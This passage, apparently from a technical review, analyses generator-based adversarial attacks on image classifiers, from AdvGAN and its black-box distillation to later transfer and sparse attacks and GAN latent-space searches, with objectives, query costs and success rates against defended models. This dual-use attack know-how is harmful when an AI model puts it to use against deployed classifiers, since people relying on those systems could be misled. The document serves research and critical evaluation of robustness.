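"Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks" also claims that AdvGAN can attack a black box "without depending on transferability", unlike earlier work by Papernot and colleagues, who had also used queries to train a local substitute. This is hard to accept, because the generator never receives a gradient from the black box. It learns to fool the local copy, and the attack succeeds when the same image also fools the target, which is what transferability means. Dynamic distillation makes transfer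 much more reliable, which is a real achievement, but the attack still depends on it.

The paper doesn't report the number of queries, which matters to an attacker who pays for each one or wants to avoid being noticed. The attacker can store the answers for clean images, but each round produces new attacked images. With $n$ images and $k$ rounds, querying every image in every round takes $n(k+1)$ queries. A hypothetical run of ten rounds with 10,000 images would take 110,000. A later competition, which Brendel, Rauber and colleagues describe in *Adversarial Vision Challenge*, encouraged attacks that need few queries and observe only the model's final decision. AdvGAN's results can't be compared on that basis. However, AdvGAN needs queries only during training, and the finished generator attacks new images without any more.

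### Attacks on adversarially trained models

To test defended models, Xiao and colleagues also trained each of the five networks with three defences. The first was adversarial training with FGSM images. The second, ensemble adversarial training, added FGSM images made against two other networks. The third was the PGD-based training of Mądry and colleagues. The table gives the range of success rates across the three defences.

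| Defended model | FGSM | Optimisation attack | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST A | 1.6–4.4% | 3.0–4.6% | 5.6–8.0% |
| MNIST B | 2.7–9.0% | 3.0–4.5% | 5.8–7.2% |
| MNIST C | 1.6–2.7% | 1.9–3.0% | 12.6–18.7% |
| ResNet | 10.0–22.8% | 10.3–21.4% | 14.3–29.5% |
| Wide ResNet | 4.7–14.9% | 7.6–13.9% | 13.9–20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest attack success rate in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and defence. The exception was the PGD-trained model B, which FGSM fooled 9.0% of the time and AdvGAN 6.6%.

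In all of these attacks, the attacker doesn't know that a defence exists, makes the images against the original undefended network, and then sends them to the retrained one. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this is a "weaker threat model", and chose it because most defences were already known to fail against attackers who targeted them directly. The test measures whether an attack still works when the target changes. It is weak evidence of how secure the defended models are, because an attacker who knew about the defence could train the generator on the defended network instead.

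In their review, Wiyatno and colleagues wrongly state that the adversarial training in these experiments used only FGSM images, so the results may not extend to stronger defences. The results include PGD-trained networks, and the review itself lists PGD adversarial training among the defences a paragraph earlier. The real gap is that the comparison leaves out PGD as an attack.

### Are ordinary errors counted?

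Every classifier gets some clean images wrong, and adversarial training often adds to these errors. If an experiment counts every wrong answer on an attacked image as a success, the success rate includes mistakes the model would have made anyway. Xiao and colleagues don't report the defended models' accuracy on clean images or say whether they excluded images these models already mislabelled.

Their own figures suggest that, on CIFAR-10, ordinary errors make up much of the total. In a second set of tests, they attacked the PGD-trained ResNet with FGSM images made against the Wide ResNet. It mislabelled 23.0% of them, compared with 22.8% of the FGSM images made against the undefended ResNet. For the optimisation attack, the corresponding figures were 21.7% and 21.4%. If the perturbations were causing many of these errors, those made against the ResNet should have caused more than those made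 against the Wide ResNet. More plausibly, the PGD-trained ResNet mislabels roughly a fifth of the images whatever perturbation they carry.

That reading also implies that any wrong label counts as a success in the table, even though the paper focuses on targeted attacks. If only the target label counted, ordinary errors could not produce a rate above 20%, because a misclassified clean image would match a randomly chosen target label only about one time in nine.

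If the PGD-trained ResNet's error rate on clean images is about 21%, then AdvGAN's perturbations added about eight percentage points of error to reach 29.5%. The black-box version reached 24.3%, adding about three points. These increases are estimates because the clean accuracies are missing.

The result for MNIST model C is much more convincing. FGSM fooled the ensemble-trained and PGD-trained versions of this network only 1.6% of the time, and it probably corrected few of the model's ordinary errors. Those errors can therefore explain very little of AdvGAN's 13.5% and 12.6% success rates against the same two networks.

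### The MNIST challenge

A public contest gave AdvGAN a more independent test. In *MNIST challenge*, Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) invited anyone to attack a PGD-trained network by changing each pixel by at most 0.3. They published the architecture and training code but kept the network's parameters secret. Entrants emailed an attacked version of all 10,000 MNIST test images, and the organisers ranked the entries by the network's accuracy on those images, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

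AdvGAN came first, reducing the network's accuracy on the 10,000 images to 92.76%. The runner-up, PGD against three adversarially trained copies of the network, reduced it to 93.54%. AdvGAN is still in first place, but the organisers stopped accepting black-box entries on 15 October 2017, three weeks after its submission, so later methods could not compete.

The contest also wasn't much of a test of dynamic distillation, because entrants couldn't query the secret network freely. They received its predictions only by submitting a complete set of images, although they could train as many similar networks as they liked with the published code. Xiao and colleagues don't say which local model they used for their entry.

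With access to the robust network's parameters, the reported accuracy was 88.93% under AdvGAN, compared with 91.69% under the optimisation attack, 93.66% under PGD and 95.23% under FGSM. AdvGAN's generator was trained against the robust network itself, so the attacker knew the exact target, unlike in the tests on defended models.

AdvGAN's lead over PGD depends on how much computation PGD gets. After the black-box contest closed, Madry and colleagues released the secret network and opened a second leaderboard for attacks with full access. PGD with 100 steps reduced that network's accuracy to 92.52%, and repeating it from 50 random starting points reduced it to 89.62%. Twelve later entries did better than AdvGAN's 88.93%, starting with 88.85% in May 2018 and ending with 88.00% in August 2021. AdvGAN isn't on this leaderboard, and Xiao and colleagues seem to have attacked the network whose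 parameters were already public, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. But the two networks share an architecture and a training method, so AdvGAN seems to have been close to the best attacks of its time, with later ones overtaking it by less than one percentage point.

Coming that close is impressive because AdvGAN needs only one pass through a generator per image, while PGD with 50 restarts needs 5,000 gradient steps. The comparison would be less favourable to AdvGAN if Xiao and colleagues trained a generator for each target label and kept the best result for each image, but they don't say whether they did.

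These scores also depend on what kind of robustness the network has. *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST* reports that this defence does not do much better than rounding every pixel to black or white. Most MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, and a change of 0.3 can't push them past the midpoint, so rounding removes most of the perturbation. The same study found that the network remains highly vulnerable to perturbations measured by the L2 norm. Beating other attacks by a few dozen images under this L∞ limit shows that an attack can find the few weaknesses left on MNIST, but it may not indicate how well the attack would work on photographs.

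### Why AdvGAN did better on defended models

Xiao and colleagues suggest that AdvGAN's images survive defences because the generator is trained to draw them from the true data distribution. They didn't test this. The experiment that removed the discriminator used undefended classifiers, so it doesn't show whether the discriminator helps against adversarial training.

The results for the three MNIST models count against this explanation. The discriminator learns from the same digits in each case, so it should help by roughly the same amount. But AdvGAN beat the better of the other two attacks by about 11 to 16 points on model C, and by less than four points on models A and B.

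AdvGAN fooled the defended versions of model B more often when it had less access to the undefended model. With white-box access, it succeeded 5.8% to 7.2% of the time. When Xiao and colleagues treated model B as a black box and worked from a copy, it succeeded 10.3% to 12.2% of the time. This is surprising, because less access should not help an attacker. But the copy had model C's architecture, and model C also gave AdvGAN its high success rates in the white-box version of this test. The network that the generator trains against may matter more here than how realistic the images look. This can't be the whole explanation, since FGSM and the optimisation attack did no better when they used model C.

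The choice of rival attacks probably accounts for some of AdvGAN's lead. The optimisation attack penalises large perturbations, and Xiao and colleagues set its confidence margin $\kappa$ to zero, so it can stop as soon as the target label scores as high as any other. Retraining moves the boundary between classes, and an image that has barely crossed the old boundary is likely to fall back on the correct side. AdvGAN also had a margin of zero, but its hinge loss did less to keep perturbations small. A fairer test would have given the optimisation attack a larger margin and allowed it the full perturbation of 0.3.

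Attacks that optimise each image separately can also overfit to the source network. Wiyatno and colleagues describe experiments by Dong and colleagues in which an iterative version of FGSM became less successful as it took more steps, which Dong's group attributed to overfitting. AdvGAN's generator uses the same parameters for every image, which may push it towards weaknesses that many images share and that are more likely to survive retraining. This explanation would apply equally to a generator trained without a discriminator.

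The black-box comparison was also uneven because AdvGAN queried model B to train its copy, while FGSM and the optimisation attack made no queries and used images made against model A. The difference in success rates therefore reflects both the generator and the queries. Running PGD against the same dynamically trained copy would separate the two effects.

Karantonis, whose code also failed to reproduce the ImageNet result, tested his version on the challenge's secret network. The network kept an accuracy of 98.12%, compared with 92.76% in the original result. Even plain FGSM had reduced accuracy further, to 97.66%, against the publicly released robust network. Against an ordinary MNIST network with no defence, his black-box attack left an accuracy of 85.49%. He had not implemented either form of distillation, and believes this explains much of the difference. His results are consistent with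 the low success rates of the static attack, but they can't confirm what Xiao and colleagues reported for the dynamic one.

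## Later perturbation generators

Most later generators keep AdvGAN's basic design, in which one network perturbs any image in a single pass, but they drop the discriminator and replace the penalty on large perturbations with a hard limit on their size. Their purpose has also shifted from fooling one known classifier to fooling classifiers that the attacker has never seen or queried.

### Generators without a discriminator

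Before AdvGAN, Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained attack networks (ATNs) against several MNIST classifiers and against Inception ResNet v2, an ImageNet classifier. An ATN $g$ either redraws the whole image or produces a perturbation to add to it. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018) writes the training objective as

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{x} \beta\, L_X\big(g(x), x\big) + L_Y\big(f(g(x)), f(x)\big).$$

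Here $L_X$ measures how far the attacked image is from the original, and $L_Y$ compares the classifier's outputs for the two. $L_Y$ favours outputs that rank the attacker's target class first but otherwise change as little as possible, so the classifier might rate an attacked image of a 3 as most likely an 8, then a 3.

Only the weight $\beta$ limits the size of an ATN's perturbations, so they have no fixed bound. The adversarial images also transferred poorly to other classifiers. Wiyatno and colleagues report that training one ATN against several networks at once, by averaging their gradients, improved transfer.

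In 2018, Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*, added the missing bound. Their method, GAP, multiplies the generator's output by

$$\min\left(1, \frac{\epsilon}{\|G(x)\|_p}\right),$$

the usual projection for an L2 limit. GAP also uses it for L∞ limits, where one extreme pixel shrinks the whole perturbation, whereas clipping would cut only that pixel.

For untargeted attacks, GAP minimises $-\log H(k(x_a), y)$, where $x_a$ is the attacked image, $k(x_a)$ is the classifier's class probabilities and $H$ is their cross-entropy with the correct label $y$. Because of the outer logarithm, increasing an image's cross-entropy lowers the loss by less once the classifier is already badly wrong about that image.

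GAP can produce a separate perturbation for each image or a universal one, a single pattern that fools the classifier when added to most images. For a universal perturbation, the generator's input is a fixed block of random noise instead of a photograph, so its output is always the same. The attacker can store that output and doesn't need to run a network during the attack.

Universal perturbations are convenient, but they succeed less often than per-image perturbations in targeted attacks. Poursaeed and colleagues attacked Inception v3 using ten randomly chosen target classes and a perturbation limit of 10 on the 0–255 scale. A universal perturbation produced the target label for 52.0% of images on average, compared with 89.1% for per-image perturbations.

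In untargeted attacks under the same limit, the universal perturbation changed VGG-16's prediction for 83.7% of images, but the per-image generator did so for only 80.8%. A per-image generator could ignore its input and output the universal pattern, so it should do at least as well. Its training evidently did not reach the best available solution.

Poursaeed and colleagues also tried adding a discriminator's loss while training universal perturbations and reported "sub-optimal results", without giving figures. Xiao and colleagues had found the opposite for AdvGAN on MNIST, but the two findings may be compatible. A discriminator can easily learn to recognise one pattern that appears on every attacked image, so its loss would work directly against a universal perturbation.

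### AdvGAN++

Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019), in *AdvGAN++*, kept the discriminator and changed what the generator receives. Instead of the image, their generator takes the features $h(x)$ that the target model computes in its last convolutional layer, together with a random vector $z$. They chose features because earlier work had found a model's internal layers to be especially vulnerable to adversarial changes. The generator returns a complete image, $x_a = G(z, h(x))$, and the objective is

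$$\min_G \max_D \; L_{\text{GAN}} + \alpha\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[M_y(x_a)\big] + \beta\, \mathbb{E}_x\big[\|x - x_a\|_2\big],$$

where $M_y(x_a)$ is the probability that the target model gives to the correct label.

This design gives up AdvGAN's main practical advantage, because the attacker needs continued access to the target model and must run most of it on each new image to extract the image's features. The generator's task is also harder than in AdvGAN, because it must reconstruct the image from features that probably lack much of its detail. The L2 penalty discourages differences between the generated image and the original but sets no hard limit on them, and the paper doesn't report how large the perturbations were.

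Against undefended networks, AdvGAN++ succeeded 98.4% of the time on MNIST model C, 97.2% on the ResNet and 99.92% on the Wide ResNet. Mangla and colleagues list 97.9%, 94.7% and 99.3% for AdvGAN, but the 97.9% is its result for model A. AdvGAN's result for model C was 98.3%, so AdvGAN++ improved on it by 0.1 percentage points.

The gains were larger on adversarially trained networks, again with images made against the undefended originals:

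| Defended model | AdvGAN | AdvGAN++ |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST C | 12.6–18.7% | 20.0–28.0% |
| ResNet | 14.3–29.5% | 29.4–34.7% |
| Wide ResNet | 13.9–20.8% | 23.5–43.2% |

Mangla and colleagues seem to have switched AdvGAN's figures for ensemble training and PGD-based training, two of the three defences, with each other, but AdvGAN++ is ahead either way. The missing perturbation sizes are a more serious problem. Without them, the results don't show whether AdvGAN++ did better because features are a better input or because it changed the images more.

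### Fooling classifiers the attacker has never seen

AdvGAN's black-box attack queried the target to train a copy of it. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead trains the generator against a surrogate, usually a public classifier, and hopes that the perturbations also fool the target. This requires no queries to the target.

Muzammal Naseer and colleagues took this approach in *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), with a method that later papers call CDA. The generator outputs an unrestricted image, a projection brings every pixel to within ε of the original, and the surrogate model classifies the result. The training images can be paintings or cartoons even if the target models classify photographs.

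For an untargeted attack, the generator maximises the relativistic cross-entropy

$$H\big(f(x_a) - f(x),\; y\big),$$

where $f$ gives the surrogate's raw class scores and $H$ first converts their differences into probabilities. It therefore measures how far the attack has moved the scores, not where they ended up.

The subtraction helps most at the start of training. Suppose the surrogate has 1,000 classes and gives the correct one a probability of 99%. Under ordinary cross-entropy, the gradient on the correct class's score has a size of 0.01. With the subtraction, if the perturbation has had no effect yet, all the score differences are zero, so each class gets a probability of 0.001 and the gradient has a size of 0.999. The generator therefore gets a strong signal even from images that the surrogate classifies confidently.

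CDA still depends on the surrogate's final scores, which are tied to one set of labels. LTP, which Krishna Kanth Nakka and Mathieu Salzmann introduced in 2021, attacks an intermediate layer $l$ instead. Its generator maximises the distance between the surrogate's features for the clean and attacked images:

$$\big\|f_l(x) - f_l(x_a)\big\|_2^2.$$

Classifiers with different labels may still detect similar textures and shapes in their middle layers. *NAT* (Nakka and Alahi, 2025) tested this on nine classifiers of birds, aircraft and cars, with an L∞ limit of 10 out of 255. The generators had not been trained on these datasets. CDA lowered the classifiers' average accuracy from 90.8% to 70.7%, and LTP lowered it to 50.1%.

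Nakka and Alahi also found a weakness in LTP, whose generator puts almost the same circular texture on every image. They found that about 83% of the 512 neurons (here, convolutional channels) in the attacked layer had hardly changed. LTP was designed to perturb each image separately, but it came close to learning a universal perturbation.

NAT trains a separate generator for each neuron $j$, with the loss restricted to that neuron:

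$$\max_{G_j} \; \big\|f_l^{\,j}(x) - f_l^{\,j}(x_a)\big\|_2^2.$$

Nakka and Alahi first trained all 512 generators on about 3% of the ImageNet training set, which took 15 minutes each and 128 hours in total. They ranked the generators by how well they fooled a second model, DenseNet-121, and trained the best 40 on the full set. Under the same limit of 10, the top-ranked generator changed the predictions of 16 convolutional networks for 84.0% of images on average, compared with 71.5% for LTP. The 16 networks included DenseNet-121, but one network contributes too little to the average to explain the gap.

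Trying ten NAT generators on each image raised the success rate to 93.9%, counting an image as a success if any of the ten attempts worked. Because the attacker needs ten chances at the target, NAT's single-attempt rate is the fair comparison with LTP.

NAT did much worse on vision transformers, where its single-attempt rate was 25.0%. These models divide an image into patches and use attention to relate them. NAT's surrogate was VGG-16, a convolutional network, and features that matter to a convolutional network may matter less to a transformer.

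Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, used transformers as surrogates. Their method, dSVA, attacks two that learned without labels: DINO, which learned by matching different views of the same image, and MAE, which learned by filling in hidden patches. Wu and colleagues expected DINO's features to capture overall shape and MAE's to capture texture. The generator minimises

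$$\lambda \cos\big(F_{\text{D}}(x), F_{\text{D}}(x_a)\big) + (1-\lambda)\cos\big(F_{\text{M}}(x), F_{\text{M}}(x_a)\big),$$

where $F_{\text{D}}$ and $F_{\text{M}}$ are features from the two models, weighted by how much attention each model pays to each part of the image. Wu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5 and clipped the result to an L∞ limit of 10.

Across 12 classifiers, dSVA's average success rate was 79.5%. CDA averaged 64.3% with its best convolutional surrogate, but 75.6% when Wu and colleagues trained it against an ordinary vision transformer. Most of dSVA's advantage over CDA therefore seems to come from its transformer surrogate, and only about four points from its new loss and label-free features. The loss and features made a larger difference on six adversarially trained classifiers, where dSVA averaged 73.3% and the transformer-trained CDA averaged 61.1%.

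### What replaced the discriminator

Of the methods after AdvGAN described so far, only AdvGAN++ trains a discriminator. Naseer and colleagues call their surrogate a discriminator and write it as $D$, and Wu and colleagues call their loss "discriminative", but in both cases the second network is a pretrained model whose parameters never change.

These methods train image-to-image networks on a fixed loss. They are not GANs in the sense of Goodfellow and colleagues, because no second network learns to counter the generator. The surrogate provides the training signal for misclassification, as the target model did in AdvGAN, and the norm bound replaces the discriminator in keeping the image close to a natural one. Training is simpler because it doesn't require balancing two competing networks.

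The bound is a crude substitute for a discriminator, though, because it limits how much each pixel changes but doesn't penalise unnatural patterns within that limit. A trained discriminator would probably learn to detect LTP's repeated circular texture, for example.

The limits on perturbation size have also loosened. AdvGAN's limit on ImageNet was about 2.5 brightness levels out of 255, while GAP, NAT and dSVA allow 10, and recent comparisons allow 16. A discriminator might improve realism more at these larger limits, where perturbations are easier to see, but most methods that use them no longer include a discriminator.

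### How generators compare with per-image attacks

Success rates from different papers are hard to compare because the surrogates, perturbation limits and test models differ. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, reviewed more than a hundred transfer attacks and tested them under the same settings. They used 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images and an L∞ limit of 16/255, four times the 4/255 usually used to test robust ImageNet models. They attacked four convolutional networks, four vision transformers and five defences.

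The table shows four of the seven generators Wang and colleagues tested and three attacks that optimise each image separately. MI-FGSM is an iterative version of FGSM with momentum. MEF searches for perturbations that still work after small changes, and OPS averages over many random transformations and perturbations. The overall figure is Wang and colleagues' average over all 13 targets. The group figures average their results for individual models, excluding ResNet-50 because it was the surrogate for the per-image attacks.

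| Attack | Type | Convolutional | Transformers | Defences | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTP | Generator | 99.0% | 78.9% | 52.7% | 75.1% |
| CDA | Generator | 97.8% | 60.8% | 54.3% | 69.6% |
| dSVA | Generator | 90.0% | 53.0% | 42.1% | 58.5% |
| GE-AdvGAN | Generator | 86.7% | 23.8% | 51.2% | 52.2% |
| MI-FGSM | Per image | 49.6% | 22.8% | 31.5% | 38.3% |
| MEF | Per image | 93.6% | 81.6% | 60.3% | 77.5% |
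| OPS | Per image | 98.7% | 94.8% | 82.0% | 91.2% |

The best generator easily beats a simple iterative attack and comes close to MEF, the strongest of the attacks that only improve the gradient calculation. OPS performs much better than every generator, mainly because of its results on transformers and defences. A per-image attack therefore suits an attacker with a few images and a surrogate model, while LTP makes more sense for very large numbers of images.

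The ranking of the generators, which leaves out NAT, is less secure. Wang and colleagues name ResNet-50 as the default surrogate, but they don't name a surrogate in the caption of their generator table. Five of the seven generators fooled VGG-16 more often than ResNet-50, which suggests that some were trained against another network. dSVA fooled the Swin transformer 53.1% of the time here, but 59.8% in its own paper, which used a much tighter limit. A looser limit should make an attack stronger, so the two tests must differ in some other important way, such as the trained generator or the exact version of the target.

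Mistakes that the models would make even without an attack probably inflate the scores against defended models, as in AdvGAN's tests. Against the adversarially trained network, FGSM scored 40.0%, MI-FGSM 40.6% and LTP 41.1%, so LTP's perturbations may have had almost no effect on it.

### Limiting the number of changed pixels

Some generators limit the L0 norm, the number of pixels that change, rather than only the size of each change. In *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, Song and Jung (2026) studied three of these generators. The target was to change 10% of the pixels, or about 5,000 in a 224 × 224 image, by at most 10/255 each.

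TSAA, a 2022 method, shows how such a generator works. It outputs a full set of perturbation values $P$ and a mask $M$ of zeros and ones, and multiplies them so that only the selected pixels change. Training minimises

$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda L_{\text{spa}},$$

where $L_{\text{adv}}$ rewards misclassification and $L_{\text{spa}}$ penalises selecting many pixels. There is no discriminator here either. As with AdvGAN's hinge loss, the penalty sets no hard limit, and researchers had to find a suitable value of $\lambda$ by trial and error.

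Song and Jung adjust $\lambda$ automatically. After each pass through the training data, they measure the average share of changed pixels, $\rho$, and compare it with the target $\rho^*$:

$$e = \frac{\rho - \rho^*}{\rho^*}, \qquad v \leftarrow (1-c)\,v + \kappa e, \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \max(0, \lambda + v).$$

If the generator changes 15% of pixels and the target is 10%, $e$ is 0.5 and pushes $\lambda$ up. If it changes too few, $e$ is negative and pushes $\lambda$ down. The constant $\kappa$ sets the size of each correction, and $c$ controls how much of the previous correction carries over.

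This brought all three generators to within one percentage point of the target. It also raised TSAA's average success rate on five unseen convolutional networks from 25.2% to 40.8%, even though TSAA changed slightly fewer pixels than before. The success rate of GPG, a newer generator, rose from 33.0% to 42.1%, while that of the third, EGS-TSSA, hardly changed. EGS-TSSA can select only pixels in regions that are important to the surrogate's output, and Song and Jung found that this restriction removed the benefit.

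An average of 10% still allows many individual images to exceed 10%. Song and Jung applied the limit to each image and counted every violation as a failure. More than 60% of the original TSAA and GPG perturbations exceeded the limit, and the two methods' success rates, averaged over ten convolutional and transformer targets, were only 6.4% and 8.0%. PGD₀ and a version of sPGD, two per-image attacks that enforce the limit by projection, reached 12.8% and 13.6%.

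With the automatic adjustment, TSAA reached 15.7% and GPG 13.7%. GPG's lead over sPGD is too small to mean much, particularly as the generators were tested on 50,000 images and the per-image attacks on only 5,000. Song and Jung leave control over individual images to future work. An attacker could already enforce the limit by keeping only the largest 10% of the changes in each image, but this might weaken the attack, as clipping can when it is applied only after training.

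## Searching a GAN for realistic inputs that are misclassified

AdvGAN and its successors train a generator to attack a classifier by altering existing images. An attacker can instead use an ordinary pretrained GAN, such as one trained on handwritten digits or faces, without further training. The generator turns latent vectors into images, and the attacker searches for a vector whose image the target model mislabels. No norm bound applies, because the image doesn't have to be close to any existing one. The attacker relies on the generator to keep the image realistic.

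Searching a GAN is slower than using AdvGAN because every new image needs its own search, but the attacker can use one generator against any number of classifiers without retraining it.

### Searching near a known image

Zhao, Dua and Singh (2017), in *Generating Natural Adversarial Examples*, started from a real image $x$ and looked for a similar one that the classifier labels differently. A generator only turns latent vectors into images, so they also needed a way to go from an image to a latent vector. They trained a Wasserstein GAN on unlabelled data and then a separate network, the inverter $I$, with the objective

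$$\min_I \; \mathbb{E}_x \|G(I(x)) - x\| + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_z\big[\mathcal{L}(z, I(G(z)))\big].$$

The $x$ term rewards the inverter when an image survives the trip to a latent vector and back. The $z$ term does the same for a latent vector that goes to an image and back, with $\mathcal{L}$ measuring the difference (for images, the L2 distance). The attack then looks for

$$z^* = \arg\min_{\tilde z} \|\tilde z - I(x)\| \quad \text{such that} \quad f(G(\tilde z)) \ne f(x),$$

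and its output is the image $G(z^*)$.

The simplest search draws 5,000 random latent vectors within a distance of 0.01 of $I(x)$, generates an image from each, and runs the classifier on all of them. If no label changes, it tries distances between 0.01 and 0.02, and so on outwards. Once some labels change, it returns whichever of those images has the latent vector closest to $I(x)$. Against LeNet, a small convolutional network for MNIST, the adversarial images lay at an average latent distance of 1.61. The search would need about 160 rounds to reach that distance, or 800,000 queries for one image.

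A faster version first samples from a large region around $I(x)$. Whenever any samples change the label, it reduces the radius to the distance of the closest one and samples again inside. If none do, it concentrates its samples in the outer half of the range. Once the range is narrow, it searches inwards in thin shells until several in a row contain no label change. Zhao and colleagues found this version about four times faster, with similar results. Both searches can miss a closer adversarial image, so the distance they return is only an upper bound on the smallest successful change.

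The search needs only the classifier's labels, so it also works on classifiers that have no gradients, such as random forests. In one MNIST example, it dimmed the vertical stroke of a 5, and LeNet labelled the result a 3. Zhao and colleagues present such images as evidence of what a classifier relies on. The example also shows a weakness of the method, because fading that stroke makes a 5 look more like a real 3. The search requires only that the classifier's label change, and doesn't check whether the true label has changed too. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that they assume small latent changes preserve the class, and that some of their larger changes did not.

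Their small user study doesn't settle the matter, because they didn't ask participants which digit they saw, only how natural the images looked and how close they were to the originals. They used 20 digits and collected 13 responses to each question. Participants thought that 71% of the images made against LeNet looked handwritten, and 78% of the time they found the changes more natural than those made by FGSM.

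The method is more distinctive on text, where an attacker can't add a faint perturbation to a word. Zhao and colleagues used an autoencoder to turn sentences into continuous vectors, so that they could search near a sentence as they did near an image. They attacked classifiers that predict whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Given the premise "The man wearing blue jean shorts is grilling", the hypothesis "The man is walking his dog" is a contradiction. The search changed the hypothesis to "The person is walking a dog", and a classifier based on an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, classified it as following from the premise. People would surely still call this a contradiction, so this example is a clearer success than the faded 5.

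A more accurate classifier, TreeLSTM, changed its answer only when the hypothesis became "A man is winning a race", which has a different meaning. With digits, the more accurate classifier also needed larger changes. The random forest, with 90.5% accuracy, misclassified inputs at an average latent distance of 1.24, compared with 1.61 for LeNet, which had 98.7% accuracy. Tests on 80 other digit classifiers showed a similar trend, and Zhao and colleagues suggest using this distance to compare classifiers when no labelled data is available.

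### Generating a new image of a chosen class

Song and colleagues did away with the starting image. An attacker who wants to fool a car's sign recognition, they point out, could put stickers on an existing stop sign but could also manufacture a new one with a different font or size. Their definition of an unrestricted adversarial example covers both. If $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of images that look realistic to people, the unrestricted adversarial examples are

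$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \ne f(x)\},$$

where $o$ is again the label people would give and $f$ is the classifier. All perturbation-based adversarial examples belong to this set, as does any ordinary photograph that the classifier happens to get wrong. It is therefore no surprise that such examples exist for an imperfect classifier. What matters is whether an attacker can produce them on demand, including against classifiers with strong defences.

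A new image has no labelled original nearby, so its true label has to come from somewhere else. Song and colleagues used an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator $g(z, y)$ takes a class $y$ along with the latent vector. An attacker who wants a 3 that the target model labels 8 sets $y_{\text{source}}$ to 3 and $y_{\text{target}}$ to 8, then adjusts $z$ by gradient descent to lower

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_0 + \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_1 + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_2.$$

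This is a white-box attack, because the gradient passes through the target model. The generator's parameters stay fixed.

The attack term is

$$\mathcal{L}_0 = -\log f\big(y_{\text{target}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big),$$

which falls as the target model becomes more confident that the generated 3 is an 8. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead raises the probability of whichever wrong class is currently the most likely.

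The search starts from a random latent vector $z^0$ with $m$ entries, and a second term discourages it from going far:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{i=1}^m \max\big(|z_i - z_i^0| - \epsilon,\; 0\big).$$

With $\epsilon = 0.1$, moving an entry by 0.1 adds no penalty, and moving it by 0.3 adds $0.2/m$. Like AdvGAN's hinge loss, this is a penalty and not a hard limit. Its main purpose is to keep the results varied, since without it searches from different starting points might all end at the same image.

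The last term brings in the auxiliary classifier $c$ that was part of the GAN's training:

$$\mathcal{L}_2 = -\log c\big(y_{\text{source}} \mid g(z, y_{\text{source}})\big).$$

The $\lambda_2$ term penalises images that $c$ doesn't recognise as a 3. This helps only if $c$ and the target model make different mistakes, which Song and colleagues hypothesise that they do. They set $\lambda_2$ to 0 in all of their MNIST experiments, so there the attack relied entirely on the generator to produce the requested class. They used the term only on the other two datasets.

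If the target model still doesn't give the wrong label after a few hundred steps, the attacker draws a new $z^0$ and starts again.

A noise-augmented version adds a small trainable perturbation to the generated image:

$$g(z, \tau, y) = g(z, y) + \epsilon_{\text{attack}} \tanh(\tau).$$

The attacker optimises $z$ and $\tau$ together, keeping every pixel's change below $\epsilon_{\text{attack}}$. This reaches images that the generator can't produce alone. The limit was 0.03 on colour images and 0.3 on MNIST, where AdvGAN's tests also used 0.3. Song and colleagues note that replacing the generator with a lookup table of test images makes the objective much like that of FGSM or PGD.

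### Why such images should exist

Song and colleagues apply the linear explanation of adversarial examples to the latent vector instead of the pixels. Suppose a two-class classifier decides by the sign of a score $s$, and the score of a generated image is roughly linear in $z$:

$$s(g(z, y)) \approx w \cdot z + b.$$

If $z$ has $m$ entries and the weights in $w$ have an average magnitude of $a$, moving each entry of $z$ by $\epsilon$ in the harmful direction changes the score by $\epsilon a m$. Many small latent changes can therefore add up to a different prediction.

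The argument assumes an ideal generator that gives a legitimate image of class $y$ for every latent vector. It also assumes that the score is nearly linear in $z$, although $z$ passes through two deep networks. Latent vectors are also short. Zhao and colleagues used 64 numbers for a 784-pixel MNIST digit, so the sum has far fewer terms and each one has to contribute more.

This approach probably depends mostly on the assumption of an ideal generator, one that never produces an image of the wrong class from any latent vector. With such a generator, the attacker wouldn't need to take small steps, because any realistic image of a 3 that the classifier mislabels would count as a successful attack, however far it was from the starting point.

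Real generators do sometimes produce the wrong class, and Song and colleagues give a separate argument for why the classifier is more likely to be at fault. They consider a random linear function with $m$ inputs and $n$ outputs, whose weights are independent and no larger than $K$. If no input changes by more than $\epsilon$, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the average change per output is at most

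$$\epsilon K m + 4 \epsilon K \sqrt{\frac{m\,(m \log 2 + \log \frac{1}{\delta})}{n}}.$$

This bound increases with the number of inputs and decreases with the number of outputs. A generator has few inputs and many outputs, so a small step in the latent vector should change the image only slightly. A classifier has many inputs and few outputs, so a slight change to the image may still change its prediction a lot.

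This is suggestive at best. The weights of trained networks aren't independent, and Song and colleagues say they have not proved the result for non-linear functions. The bound also shows only that the generator's output can't move much, not that the classifier's output does. A small average change per pixel can hide a large change in a few places, such as a new stroke that turns a 3 into an 8, so somebody has to look at the generated images to find out what they show.

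### What human labellers saw

Song and colleagues had Mechanical Turk workers label the images. Five workers saw each image, and each worker chose a class, or "N/A" if it didn't look like a legitimate image of any class. The majority vote counted as the true label. On ordinary MNIST digits, this procedure gave the correct label 99.6% of the time. The study used MNIST, photographs of house numbers (SVHN), and celebrity faces that the classifier had to label as male or female (CelebA), because people find these tasks easy.

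The success rate in these experiments is the share of images that workers assigned to the class the attacker had requested. It does not measure how often the images fool the target model, because the search keeps only images that do.

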